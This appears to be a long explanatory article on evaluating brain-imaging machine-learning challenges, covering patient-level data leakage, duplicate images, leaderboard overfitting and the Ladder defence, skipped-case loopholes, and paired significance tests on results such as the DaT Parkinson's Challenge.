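| Scan | Other scans of the same patients | It works on repeat scans of patients it was trained on | It works on a new patient |
| Patient | New patients from the same hospitals | It works on similar patients at those hospitals | It works at another hospital |
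| Hospital | Patients and scanners at other hospitals | It works at hospitals like the ones held out | It works in another health system |
| Country | Patients, scanners and care in another country | It works in that country | It works everywhere |
| Time | Visits after a cut-off date | It works on data from the near future | It will still work after scanners or treatments change |

Most medical claims require data to be split at least by patient, but the test cases can still come mostly from one place. In the 2025 BraTS metastasis task, most test cases came from one university in San Diego, so the score mostly measures how well a program handles new patients from that university.

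The right unit for splitting the data depends on how doctors would use the program. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an audit of research on Parkinson's disease, cites Saeb and colleagues' argument that validation should mimic the intended use. Splitting by scan would be reasonable for a program that monitors patients whose earlier scans were in its training set, but it is wrong for one that diagnoses people whose scans were not.

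Some researchers object that splitting by patient makes models look worse than they are, because they learn too little from the few patients left for training. *How You Split Matters* (2023), which compares ways of splitting repeated brain scans, discusses this objection but still recommends keeping each patient's scans in the same set. It mentions collecting data from more patients as a remedy.

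### Recognising the person instead of the disease

Leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the model before or during training. The most thoroughly measured kind occurs when slices of one person's scan are in both the training and the test set. Neighbouring slices look almost identical and have the same label, so a model can memorise a person's head and diagnosis and get the test slices right without learning anything about the disease.

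Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three networks to tell patients from healthy people on T1-weighted MRI slices. They used data from three public collections (OASIS and ADNI for Alzheimer's disease, PPMI for Parkinson's) and from one Italian hospital, Versilia. They divided each data set into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. They did this twice, once splitting the data by slice and once by person. They also gave each person in OASIS a random diagnosis, so that the labels were unrelated to disease, and ran a further experiment on that data.

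Half the people in each data set were healthy, so guessing gives about 50%. The figures are averages over the three networks:

| Data | People | Accuracy, split by slice | Accuracy, split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 96.7% | 67.0% |
| OASIS, Alzheimer's, small samples | 34 | 99.2% | 55.4% |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 95.8% | 68.4% |
| PPMI, early Parkinson's | 200 | 94.8% | 47.7% |
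| Versilia, early Parkinson's | 34 | 95.5% | 49.4% |
| OASIS, random diagnoses | 200 | 94.8% | 51.1% |

When the data were split by slice, the networks scored about 95% or more whether they could detect the disease moderately well, could not detect it at all, or had been trained on random labels. Such a score is therefore no evidence that a network can detect the disease. As Yagis and colleagues acknowledge, these three networks overfitted heavily, so the gap in accuracy between splitting by slice and splitting by patient might be smaller with better ones.

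Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, found the same effect in ADNI. Their slice-based network had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients and on healthy people) of 0.79 in validation when they split the data by person and 1.00 when they split it by slice. They then tested both versions on 200 new people. The version trained with the slice split scored 0.75, and the one trained with the person split scored 0.76. Leakage between slices from the same person had hardly harmed the network, but it had made the validation score useless, which the team could discover only by testing on new people.

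Leakage can also hide differences between methods, which matters for a leaderboard. *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (2026) compares networks of very different sizes on detecting the earliest stage of Parkinson's disease from functional MRI. Every network was close to perfect when the data were split by image, and clear differences between them appeared only when the data were split by person.

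The effect is smaller when the disease is easy to see. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used a public set of 3,064 slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour. Splitting by image instead of by patient raised the balanced accuracy of four networks by three to five percentage points. ResNet50's rose from 0.939 to 0.982, cutting its errors by about 70%. The networks' confidence scores also matched their accuracy much more closely, which made them look more trustworthy.

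ResNet50 came first with the split by image and second with the split by patient, but this reversal did not recur when Li and Oluwadare repeated the experiment with other random splits. They also tried to isolate the cause by keeping the test images fixed and replacing some training slices with slices from the test patients. Only one of five planned tests gave a significant result. They conclude that they can't separate the effect of recognizing the patient from that of other things that slices of one scan share, such as scanner settings.

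Scans of one person taken at different times also leak information if some are in the training set and others in the test set. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bäckström and colleagues in which splitting repeat scans by image instead of by person raised accuracy by eight percentage points. BraTS also has this risk, because one patient can supply two cases.

### How common the mistake has been

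Wen and colleagues checked 32 studies that used neural networks to classify Alzheimer's disease from MRI. They found clear leakage in six, and in ten more the description was too incomplete to rule it out. They write "more than half" in their abstract, but 16 of 32 is exactly half. Based on the figures in their review, the median accuracy for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people was 96% in the studies with clear or possible leakage and 88% in the others.

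The most cited of the 32 studies, one of the unclear cases, reported 99% accuracy, but two other groups that used its published code each got 82%. In *Alzheimer's Disease Brain MRI Classification*, Fung, Guan and colleagues (2019) also failed to match the published results on ADNI once they split the data by person.

Leakage may not explain every inflated result. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* reports a failed attempt to replicate a study that claimed 99.99% accuracy in distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from an early stage of mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems that fall short of dementia). Splitting the data by slice generally brought the replication much closer to the original results, but accuracy on this comparison reached only 79.55%.

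A newer audit suggests that practice has improved. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies, nearly all published between 2020 and 2023:

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low: the study confirms a split by person | 27 | 66–90% |
| Moderate: unclear description | 11 | 85–96% |
| High: clear or probable leakage | 6 | 95–99% |

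These groups differ in their data and tasks as well as in leakage. But one study tried both kinds of split, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 66% with the correct one. The share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, though the size of the fall is very uncertain because only three of the studies date from the earlier period.

According to the 2026 review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, about 31% of studies cut scans into slices or patches, and those that fed them to neural networks seldom reported whether they had kept all of each person's images in the same set.

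### Preparing the data before dividing it

Teams need to split the data by patient before they enlarge the data set. If a team first makes rotated and mirrored copies of every scan and then divides the images at random, some test images will be altered copies of training images.

Choosing measurements before setting the test set aside can also inflate accuracy, though less obviously. A researcher might start with thousands of measurements per brain, keep the 50 that differ most between patients and healthy people, and only then set some of the people aside for testing. With so many measurements, some will differ by chance, and the researcher will have picked ones that happen to differ in the test set too. Yagis and colleagues list an autism study that selected its measurements on the entire data set and reported 100% accuracy.

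Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed leakage in 17 scientific fields. According to *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, they found that the two most common forms were preparing the full data set before splitting it and putting related cases, such as slices of one scan, in both the training and test sets.

A hidden test set prevents teams from making this mistake with the final test cases, but they can still make it within their own training data and misjudge which version of their program is best. Organisers can also make it if they process all the cases together before dividing them.

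One easy check is to shuffle the diagnoses among people and run the whole procedure again. If accuracy stays well above chance, as it did when Yagis and colleagues split the data by slice, information is leaking between the training and test sets. Wen and colleagues checked their own software in a similar way. They created many artificial subjects by adding noise to one person's scan, gave them random diagnoses, and confirmed that the balanced accuracy was 0.5.

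### Duplicate patients in merged collections

Public collections often include earlier ones, and patient identifiers can be lost when collections are combined. The Brain Tumor MRI Dataset on Kaggle combines three collections and has 7,200 images. When its second version came out in February 2026, its curator said he had removed duplicates and eliminated the overlap between training and test images.

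Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) checked this claim in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* by comparing the images under every combination of mirroring and quarter turns. They traced many of the images to the collection of 233 patients that Li and Oluwadare used. Of the 1,600 test images, 1,269 (79%) had a copy in the training set. Of the 917 test images traced to that collection, 915 showed a patient who also appeared in the training set.

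An earlier audit by the same group did not check for mirrored or rotated copies, and left 832 test images that seemed clean. Only 87 remained after the group also checked for such copies and for shared patients. Accuracy was three to eight percentage points lower when the group kept all of a patient's images in the same set than when it kept only the originally detected duplicates together. Removing duplicates is not enough, because different slices of one tumour are not duplicates and can still end up in both the training and test sets.

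Challenge organisers run the same risk when they assemble cases from existing archives. If a hospital has contributed the same patient's images to two archives under different identifiers, a split by identifier can put that patient in more than one set. Splitting by archive doesn't prevent this either, unless the organisers compare the images to find duplicates.

### Test cases in the pretraining data

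Many teams adapt a network already trained on a large collection of images. If that collection included the challenge's test cases, the network was trained on them before the challenge began.

Wen and colleagues describe how test data can leak into training within a single project. A team trains a network to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, then adapts it to tell people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people. If some of the same healthy people are in the training set for the first task and the test set for the second, the network has already been trained to label them healthy.

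The damage probably depends on whether the network was trained on the test scans together with their diagnoses or outlines. If so, it may be able to reproduce the answers. Training on the scans alone may adapt it to those heads and scanners, which is a smaller advantage. Wen and colleagues similarly expect less harm from including test scans when a network only learns to compress and reconstruct images than from putting slices from one person in both the training and test sets.

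Escalante and colleagues warn organisers that competitors, or the pretrained networks they use, may already have been exposed to popular public data, which is another reason they advise using fresh data for the final ranking. The warning applies particularly to benchmarks such as ReX-MLE, which re-splits published challenge data to test AI agents. Container submission does not prevent this exposure. Organisers can ask teams to declare their pretraining data, but a team that downloads a network may not know all the data it was trained on.

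### TADPOLE: forecasts of visits that had not yet happened

The safest test data are those collected after teams submit their entries. TADPOLE, a challenge on forecasting Alzheimer's disease, was based on this idea. Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues (2020) describe the results in *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge*.

The data came from ADNI, a study that examines older people repeatedly. For training, teams received data from the past visits of 1,667 people, including brain scans, cognitive tests and genetic data. They then made forecasts for 896 people expected to continue in the study, using either everything known about them or only a limited set of measurements from the latest visit. The organisers waited for these people to return and used their visits after 1 January 2018 as the test set, which covered 219 people by the time of the evaluation.

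Nobody knew exactly when each person would return, so teams forecast three things for every month of the next five years:

- the diagnosis, as probabilities of being healthy, having mild cognitive impairment or having Alzheimer's disease;
- the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain that expand as the tissue around them shrinks;
- the score on ADAS-Cog13, a test of memory and other mental abilities.

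For the last two, teams also gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true value. The ranges did not count towards the main ranking.

The timetable was uncertain because it depended on data still being collected. In their design paper, *TADPOLE Challenge* (2018), the organisers hoped to have enough visits by November 2018 and to publish results in January 2019, but reserved the right to wait longer. The evaluation used data acquired up to April 2019. Meanwhile, teams could compare their methods on a practice leaderboard that used existing data.

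Thirty-three teams submitted 92 sets of forecasts. The organisers compared them with simple baselines, such as assuming that nothing would change since the last visit. They also added random noise to that no-change forecast 100 times and recorded the best result, to show how well a lucky guess could do. Finally, they combined all the teams' forecasts by taking their mean and their median. These are the results for forecasts based on people's full histories:

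| Target | Best team | Best simple baseline | Best random forecast | Mean of all forecasts | Median of all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (AUROC extended to three categories, higher is better) | 0.931 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.920 | 0.925 |
| Ventricles (average error, % of the volume inside the skull) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| ADAS-Cog13 (average error, points) | 4.70 | 4.19 | 4.52 | 3.75 | 5.12 |

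The best teams clearly beat the simple baselines on diagnosis and ventricle volume, but no team did so on the cognitive score. On that score, a baseline statistical model with age as its only predictor had an error of 4.19, which was significantly better than every team's forecast.

That comparison is a little unfair to the teams, because the organisers learned how well this version worked only during the evaluation. A version that also used a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease had an error of 4.75, almost the same as the best team's. Either way, the teams' more elaborate methods gained them little or nothing. Clinical trials often count a change of four points as a response to treatment, so an average error of 4.70 is too large to be very useful.

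Marinescu and colleagues add that no team's cognitive forecast was significantly better than guesswork. This is harder to interpret, because adding independent noise to the no-change forecast should normally increase its error, but the error fell from 7.05 to 4.52.

The programs did well on diagnosis, but only 18 people in the test set had moved to a worse diagnosis since their last visit in the previous phase of the study, so the result is weak evidence of how well the programs predict such changes. The best team's balanced accuracy was 0.850, compared with 0.792 for repeating the last known diagnosis. The teams had forecast five years, but the test covered an average of only 1.4 years.

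TADPOLE split the data by time rather than by patient, so teams had earlier records of the people in the test set, as a doctor would in a follow-up clinic. Their scores therefore apply to people with a history in ADNI, not to patients seen for the first time. When teams used only the latest visit, the best diagnosis score was 0.905, so a long history seems to have helped only slightly with diagnosis.

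The patients also changed over time. Those with Alzheimer's disease were 82 years old on average in the test set and 75 in the training set. The organisers think this is one reason many methods consistently forecast too high or too low. Averaging the forecasts can cancel such errors, which may be why the mean forecast did so well on the cognitive score.

A split by time keeps the test data unseen only until they are released. The TADPOLE website stayed open for new entries after the results came out, and the test data became available to researchers. Later entries can use the same file format and be scored on the same scale, but they are no longer forecasts.

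### Matched and mismatched test sets

If organisers divide a small data set purely at random, the test set may end up with too many large tumours or too few women. They can prevent this with a stratified split, which gives each set about the same proportions of patients with chosen characteristics. Wen and colleagues went further with their ADNI test set, choosing 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people of matching age and sex so that a program couldn't score well merely by detecting signs of age.

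Stratifying the split reduces chance differences between the training and test sets, but it doesn't make the results apply to a wider range of patients. It can even make the test slightly too easy, because it makes the test set more like the training set than next year's patients are likely to be.

Organisers can instead deliberately choose test data that differ from the training data, to measure how well a program works under changed conditions. Wen and colleagues trained on ADNI and tested on two other collections. AIBL, from Australia, had similar admission rules and scanner settings to ADNI. OASIS differed in both and in how it defined Alzheimer's disease. One of their networks, which analysed whole scans, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the ADNI test set, 0.86 on AIBL and 0.68 on OASIS.

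The low score on OASIS shows that the network's accuracy depends on the setting. The scanners, the patients or the definition of the disease could each be responsible. To find out, researchers would have to change one at a time, for instance by scanning the same people on two machines.

A test population may be similar enough to the training population for one task but too different for another. Wen and colleagues adapted the same network to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. It scored 0.73 on the ADNI test set but 0.50 on AIBL, which is no better than guessing.

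### When nobody describes the split

Reinke and colleagues found a sufficient description of the data split for only 19% of challenge tasks. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the observers may have been unable to retrieve some documents. Organisers did not specify the geographical origin of the training cases for 15% of tasks, or of the test cases for 13%.

Without that description, a reader can't tell which row of the table of splitting units applies. An accuracy of 95% could mean that a program is excellent on new patients, or that it has memorised individual patients, which a program can do even when their diagnoses were assigned at random. In a challenge, a mistake in the organisers' split affects every team, so the leaderboard can look orderly while ranking programs by how well they recognise patients they have already seen.

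Readers can sometimes rule out the broader claims from the number of centres alone. The median task used data from a single centre, and organisers with only one centre cannot reserve a separate hospital for testing. To assess the other claims, readers would need the organisers to state which unit, such as the patient or hospital, they kept within one set, whether any patient supplied more than one case, how they searched for duplicates, and how they processed the data before splitting them.

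## Can a leaderboard be overfitted or exploited?

Even when organisers keep each patient's data in a single set, the validation score becomes less reliable as teams adopt whichever changes raise it. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and it can happen without anyone trying to cheat.

### Picking the best of 20 versions

Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a program, all equally good, and keeps the one with the highest validation score. Assume that there are 179 validation cases, as in the BraTS metastasis task, that each version's Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 from patient to patient, and that the versions' scores are unrelated to one another. A version's average over the 179 patients then typically misses its true average by 0.25 / √179, or 0.0187. The luckiest of 20 versions is on average 1.87 times that far above the truth:

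excess = 1.87 × 0.25 / √179 = 0.035

If every version has a true average of 0.70, the team will see a best score of about 0.735 and may believe it has made progress.

In practice, one team's versions tend to fail on the same difficult patients. If an easy set of patients raises all the scores together, it doesn't help the team's favourite to stand out, so only the part of the luck that differs between versions matters. If the scores correlate at 0.9, the excess is smaller:

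excess = 1.87 × (0.25 / √179) × √(1 − 0.9) = 0.011

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found the same effect in programs that classify ordinary photographs. The programs' predictions were so similar that the test set stayed reliable for longer than the number of programs would suggest.

An excess of 0.011 can still affect the choice between configurations with similar scores. Islam and Tabassum compared six configurations on the official validation cases of the 2026 metastasis task. The best three had Dice scores of 0.713, 0.711 and 0.710 for enhancing tumour, so any of them could be the best on new patients.

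### The brainF70 audit

Another team in that task, Haobin Liu and Xin Wang, checked whether their own gains were real. In *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing*, from September 2026, they describe three steps for correcting their program's outlines. The first is the clean-up that removes small or detached patches. The second enlarges the outlines of resection cavities, which the program tended to draw too small. The third, brainF70, deletes a supposed cavity if less than 70% of it lies inside the brain. (Anything with a brightness of zero counts as outside.)

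brainF70 sounds sensible, and it helped on one case on the leaderboard. But testing every step there would have used up too many submissions, so the team turned to the 1,296 training cases. It had trained five models, each on four fifths of the cases, and used each model's predictions for the fifth that the model had not seen. It then applied the steps one after another and scored the results with the official software:

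| Steps applied | Cavity Dice, 1,296 held-out training cases | Cavity Dice, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | 0.491 | 0.532 |
| Clean-up and enlargement | 0.499 | not stated |
| Clean-up, enlargement and brainF70 | 0.497 | 0.549 |

The columns' scores differ partly because the leaderboard entry averaged all five models, so the changes within each column are more informative. The last two steps together added 0.016 on the leaderboard but only 0.006 on the training cases, where brainF70 lowered the score. It changed only six of the 1,296 cases, removing a false cavity in one fold and a real one in another.

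The team attributes the lasting part of the leaderboard gain to the enlargement and the rest to noise from a single deletion by brainF70. This is plausible, because only 22 of the validation patients have a cavity. If the enlargement also added 0.008 on the leaderboard, a rise of 0.18 in one patient's score would account for the remaining gain of about 0.008.

The leaderboard could not have tested brainF70 well, because at a rate of six in 1,296, the step would change, on average, fewer than one of the 179 cases. The team said it kept the step in its submitted container to reproduce the leaderboard score, but it recommends that others leave it out. The harm is probably slight, since the step would affect only one or two of the 303 test cases planned for the 2025 edition.

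The audit is less independent for the enlargement step because the team designed that step after seeing that the program, before any correction, scored only 0.367 on cavities in the same training cases. The improvement was small but probably real, since the score did not fall in any of the five folds.

Noise can also make a team reject a good idea. The same team tried processing each scan in more heavily overlapping blocks, but gave this up when the average validation score fell from 0.682 to 0.680. Three versions gave almost the same result, but they weren't really independent tests because they used the same models and the same 179 patients.

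Larger gains are easier to confirm. Qu and colleagues, the runners-up in the 2025 glioma task, tested their program on held-out patients after the challenge. Its special handling of resection cavities raised the average lesion-wise Dice on post-treatment scans by 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.057).

### How to get a high score without looking at the scans

In the calculation with 20 versions, the team had decided in advance what to try. A team that bases each submission on the previous scores can inflate its result much further.

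Suppose each of 179 cases requires a yes or no answer. A team submits 100 sets of random answers and reverses every set that scores below 50%. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time, so a case-by-case majority vote among the 100 sets would score about 72% on these cases, but still only 50% on new ones.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) tested a practical attack on a leaderboard run by Kaggle's rules. The displayed scores quickly became inaccurate as the number of submissions grew. In theory, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

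A team would gain little from exploiting the leaderboard if the organisers choose the winner on other cases. But Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) point out other motives in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*. An unbeatable score can discourage rivals from entering, and a team that works out the hidden answers can use them as extra training data.

### Limits, fresh cases and closed images

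The easiest defence is to limit the number of submissions. With two versions instead of 20, the excess in the first example falls from 0.035 to about 0.01. AIMS-TBI allows two submissions per phase, while Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores. But Chaibub Neto and colleagues object that such limits also prevent teams from improving their programs. This matters less if teams have enough training data to test their ideas without submitting them, as the metastasis team did.

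Teams can still overfit the validation set when the final run uses fresh cases, but this doesn't help them in the final ranking, because a program's luck with the validation patients doesn't carry over to new ones. Escalante and colleagues, who recommend allowing only one submission at this stage, write that leaderboard overfitting seems to have largely disappeared since organisers adopted this format. But if organisers reuse the same hidden cases every year, teams can gradually learn from the published rankings which methods suit those cases.

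Organisers can also keep the test images private by running the teams' containers themselves. If they have to release the images, they can mix in extra cases that don't count towards the score, without revealing which ones, as Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues suggest in *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization*. A team that wanted to correct its results by hand would then have to work through many more scans. The paper also advises against giving teams feedback on individual cases.

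### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a way to keep a public leaderboard accurate while allowing unlimited submissions. The organisers choose a step size, such as 0.01, and their software then treats each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the score and compares it with the team's displayed score.
2. If the new score is better by more than one step, it rounds the new score to the nearest step and displays it.
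3. Otherwise, it displays the old score again.

Suppose a team's displayed score is 0.70. If its next version scores 0.704, the team still sees 0.70 and can't tell whether the change raised the score slightly, left it the same or lowered it. If a later version scores 0.716, the team sees 0.72. This makes it hard to accumulate many small, lucky gains. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.01 only about 100 times, so the team can learn only a limited amount about the hidden answers, however often it submits.

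Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the displayed score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. They also designed a version that needs no step size, because it displays a new score only if the improvement is statistically significant. Their attack biased this version's scores only slightly. On real entries from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it produced almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own method, though that competition had shown little overfitting.

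The mathematical guarantee is of little use for small data sets. For 20 submissions on 179 cases, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the displayed score is within about 0.55 of the true score, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case bound, and the real error would usually be far smaller.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues showed that an attacker can also defeat the Ladder when there are few cases. They used MRI measurements from 628 people in the Alzheimer's study ADNI to predict scores on a memory and thinking test. They shuffled the scores among people, so any apparent success had to be overfitting.

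In the attack, a team submits one simple model for each measurement and notes which model last changed the displayed score. It keeps that model's measurement, tries adding each of the others in turn, and repeats. In a simulation with 120 people and 1,000 meaningless measurements, ten rounds reduced the displayed error to about 0.4, although the true error should have been close to 1.

To make the attack harder, Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest displaying the average score over bootstrap samples instead of the actual score. The added randomness hides which measurement helped. Averaging too many samples makes the score precise enough to exploit again, while averaging too few makes it too noisy to guide honest teams. A submission limit would also stop this attack, because ten rounds with 1,000 measurements take almost 10,000 submissions.

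### How much overfitting happens in practice

The largest study of leaderboard overfitting, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), found little of it in 120 Kaggle competitions, most of them unrelated to medicine. Kaggle randomly divides the test cases into a public and a private part and scores every submission on both, but teams see only the public score until the competition ends. If teams overfit the public cases, their public scores should be systematically higher than their private ones.

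Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of them, the average difference between public and private scores was under two percentage points, and it was about as likely to be negative as positive. One competition received more than 35,000 submissions without a large effect. The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was only around one percentage point. They concluded that overfitting is less of a danger than people usually assume, and questioned whether limits on reusing a test set help much.

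Roelofs and colleagues treated the five competitions with larger gaps as outliers. In one, the organisers had not split the cases randomly. Three had very small test sets, with 90 public cases in one and 100 and 209 private cases in the other two. The fifth had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

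Almost no brain-imaging challenge has that many. The median challenge task has 80 validation cases and 102 test cases, so the outliers in this study resemble a typical medical challenge more than the other competitions do. Overfitting may not have caused the gaps, though, because small sets also make both scores noisier.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, made a similar comparison for eight medical-imaging competitions on Kaggle, five on diagnosis or detection and three on segmentation. They compared what they call evaluation noise, which is how much the difference between public and private scores varied across programs, with the "winner gap", which is the winner's lead over a program that barely made the top 10%.

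In five competitions, the noise was larger than the winner gap. Varoquaux and Cheplygina name only four subjects for these: lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding in the skull. In a sixth, on outlining pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), private scores were lower than public ones by more than the winner gap. They call this overfitting, but acknowledge that the scores can also shift when the two sets contain different kinds of patients. The winner gap was larger than the noise only in the remaining two competitions, on COVID-19 and on outlining nerves.

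The two studies are compatible because scores can be right on average and still be too noisy to identify the best program. Roelofs and colleagues asked whether public scores are too high on average, while Varoquaux and Cheplygina mainly asked whether they are precise enough to tell good programs apart. Only the pneumothorax competition suggests the kind of overfitting that Roelofs and colleagues were looking for.

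The number of cases explains much of the remaining difference. The table extends the earlier calculation, again with a standard deviation of 0.25 and equally good versions chosen in advance:

| Cases | Best of 20, unrelated scores | Best of 20, correlation 0.9 | Best of 1,000, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| 179 | 0.035 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

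Trying 50 times as many versions less than doubles the amount by which the best leaderboard score overstates true performance, while going from 80 cases to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of eleven. A Kaggle competition with a very large test set can therefore accept thousands of submissions with little overfitting, but a team that tries only 20 versions on 80 validation cases may be misled. Protection against overfitting depends on the number of separate patients, so thousands of recordings from seven people provide much less of it than the same number from different people.

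### Leaving out the difficult cases

A team may also be able to raise its score by not submitting its worst results. Suppose a program has Dice scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on four patients, and a rival scores 0.8 on all of them. The rival wins with a mean of 0.80 to 0.725. But if the organisers average only the results they receive, the first team can withhold its fourth result and win with 0.90.

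When a challenge has no rule for missing results, teams can improve their rank by withholding the cases they did worst on. Maier-Hein and colleagues tested this loophole in 2018, after finding no stated rule for missing results in 82% of tasks. For a quarter of the losing entries to come first, teams would have had to leave out a median of 25% of cases, according to Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues, who ran the same experiment on a slightly different selection of tasks. But even if teams had withheld only their worst 5%, 11% of the losing entries would have come first.

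In those challenges, 17% of the 445 entries lacked results for at least one case. These entries lacked results for 16% of their cases on average, and one lacked 73%. Nobody has shown that teams omitted results on purpose, and a program that crashes on an unusual scan also leaves a result missing. In the journal version of *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein and colleagues warn that such a rule could give teams a reason to develop methods that skip difficult cases.

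Organisers can fix this by giving every missing result the worst possible score, as FOMO25 did. The worst Dice score is 0, so the team in the example would drop to 0.675 and lose. HD95 has no natural maximum, so organisers need to set a penalty in advance, as BraTS did for missed lesions.

Teams also need to know the rule for skipped cases. Islam and Tabassum's program skipped any validation case without a T2-weighted scan, which they list as a possible hidden cause of lower scores. The metastasis team behind the brainF70 audit reports that all 179 validation cases had all four scans. If so, the program skipped none of them.

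### Choosing the formula after seeing the results

Organisers can influence a ranking too. Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues imagined an organiser who picks the ranking formula to keep a particular team from winning. For each of 45 tasks from 2015, they calculated 12 rankings by varying the metric (Dice, the Hausdorff distance or HD95), the type of average (mean or median), and whether they averaged before or after ranking.

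The standard method ranks teams by their average Dice score. In 93% of the tasks, at least one alternative method produced a different winner. Even when the organiser had already announced Dice as the metric and could change only how to combine the scores, the winner changed in a third of the experiments. About 40% of the organisers consulted had not published the complete ranking method before the challenge.

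Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues found no evidence that any organiser had done this, and some organisers had a good reason for keeping the formula secret, to stop teams from tuning their programs to it. But a team can't check a ranking against a formula that nobody wrote down beforehand. The researchers therefore recommend publishing the whole design in advance, along with the scoring software, and disclosing any later change to the ranking method. MICCAI's registration of challenge designs now covers much of this.

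## How large a difference can the test set detect?

In October 2026 DrivenData, a company that runs data-science competitions, announced the winners of the DaT Parkinson's Challenge. A DaT scan uses a radioactive tracer to map the brain's dopamine transporters, which people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions gradually lose. Each program had to give the probability that a specialist would report a scan as abnormal. Daley and Shah (2026), in *Meet the winners of the DaT Parkinson's Challenge*, report that 1,009 participants made 2,219 submissions. The scans came from ten French hospital centres, and the organisers ranked the programs by log loss on 524 hidden test scans:

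| Team | Log loss (lower is better) | AUROC | Scans misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Avengers | 0.2532 | 0.959 | 57 (10.9%) |
| NavAttack | 0.2731 | 0.952 | 58 (11.1%) |
| paulonium | 0.2732 | 0.949 | 60 (11.5%) |

The number of misclassified scans depends partly on which patients happen to be in the test set. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that an unlimited supply of similar patients would give. For an error rate p on n scans, it is:

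standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.109 × 0.891 / 524) = 0.014

The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, or about seven scans. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so for the 57 errors it runs from about 43 to 71. A difference of one or three errors looks negligible compared with that range.

### Comparing programs on the same scans

Strictly, though, the standard error of one program is the wrong measure for comparing two, because all three programs processed the same 524 scans. If an unusual number of those scans were difficult, every program would have made more errors, but the differences between them would hardly have changed. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the scans on which two programs disagree.

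Daley and Shah report that all three programs misclassified the same 41 scans. The Avengers' program therefore misclassified at most 16 scans that NavAttack's got right, and NavAttack's misclassified at most 17 that The Avengers' got right. If the two programs were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed, and the difference in their error counts would have a standard error of at most √(16 + 17), or 5.7 scans. Treating the two results as coming from different patients would give a standard error of about ten scans.

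McNemar's test does this coin-toss calculation exactly. A difference of three errors is most convincing if the programs disagreed on only three scans, all in one team's favour. Three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so even then p would be 0.25. The error counts of these three programs therefore cannot differ significantly, whichever scans they disagreed on.

The Avengers won on log loss, and Daley and Shah attribute the lead mostly to better calibration. A program is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the scans it rates as 80% likely to be abnormal are abnormal. Two programs that misclassify the same scan can receive very different log-loss penalties, for example if one gave the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.05. The Avengers also had the highest AUROC, so their program may also have been slightly better at ranking abnormal scans above normal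 ones.

The lead in log loss adds up to 10.4 over the 524 scans, and how reliable it is depends on how it is spread among them. Three scans could account for all of it if NavAttack's program gave the correct answer a probability of 1% on each and The Avengers' program gave it 50%. The lead would be much more convincing if it came from small gains on hundreds of scans. It would be significant at the 5% level if the standard deviation of the scan-by-scan differences were below about 0.23.

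No such test is needed to compare second and third place. The total difference between them is about 0.05, so paulonium could have tied by raising the probability of the correct answer on a single scan from 50% to 53%.

### The paired standard error for Dice

The same reasoning works for average Dice scores. Suppose that the scores of programs A and B both vary between patients with a standard deviation of s, and that the correlation between them is r. The difference on one patient then has this variance:

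variance of (A − B) = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

Averaging over n independent patients divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

paired standard error = s × √(2(1 − r) / n)

The more often the programs score poorly on the same patients, the closer r is to 1 and the smaller the difference the test can detect.

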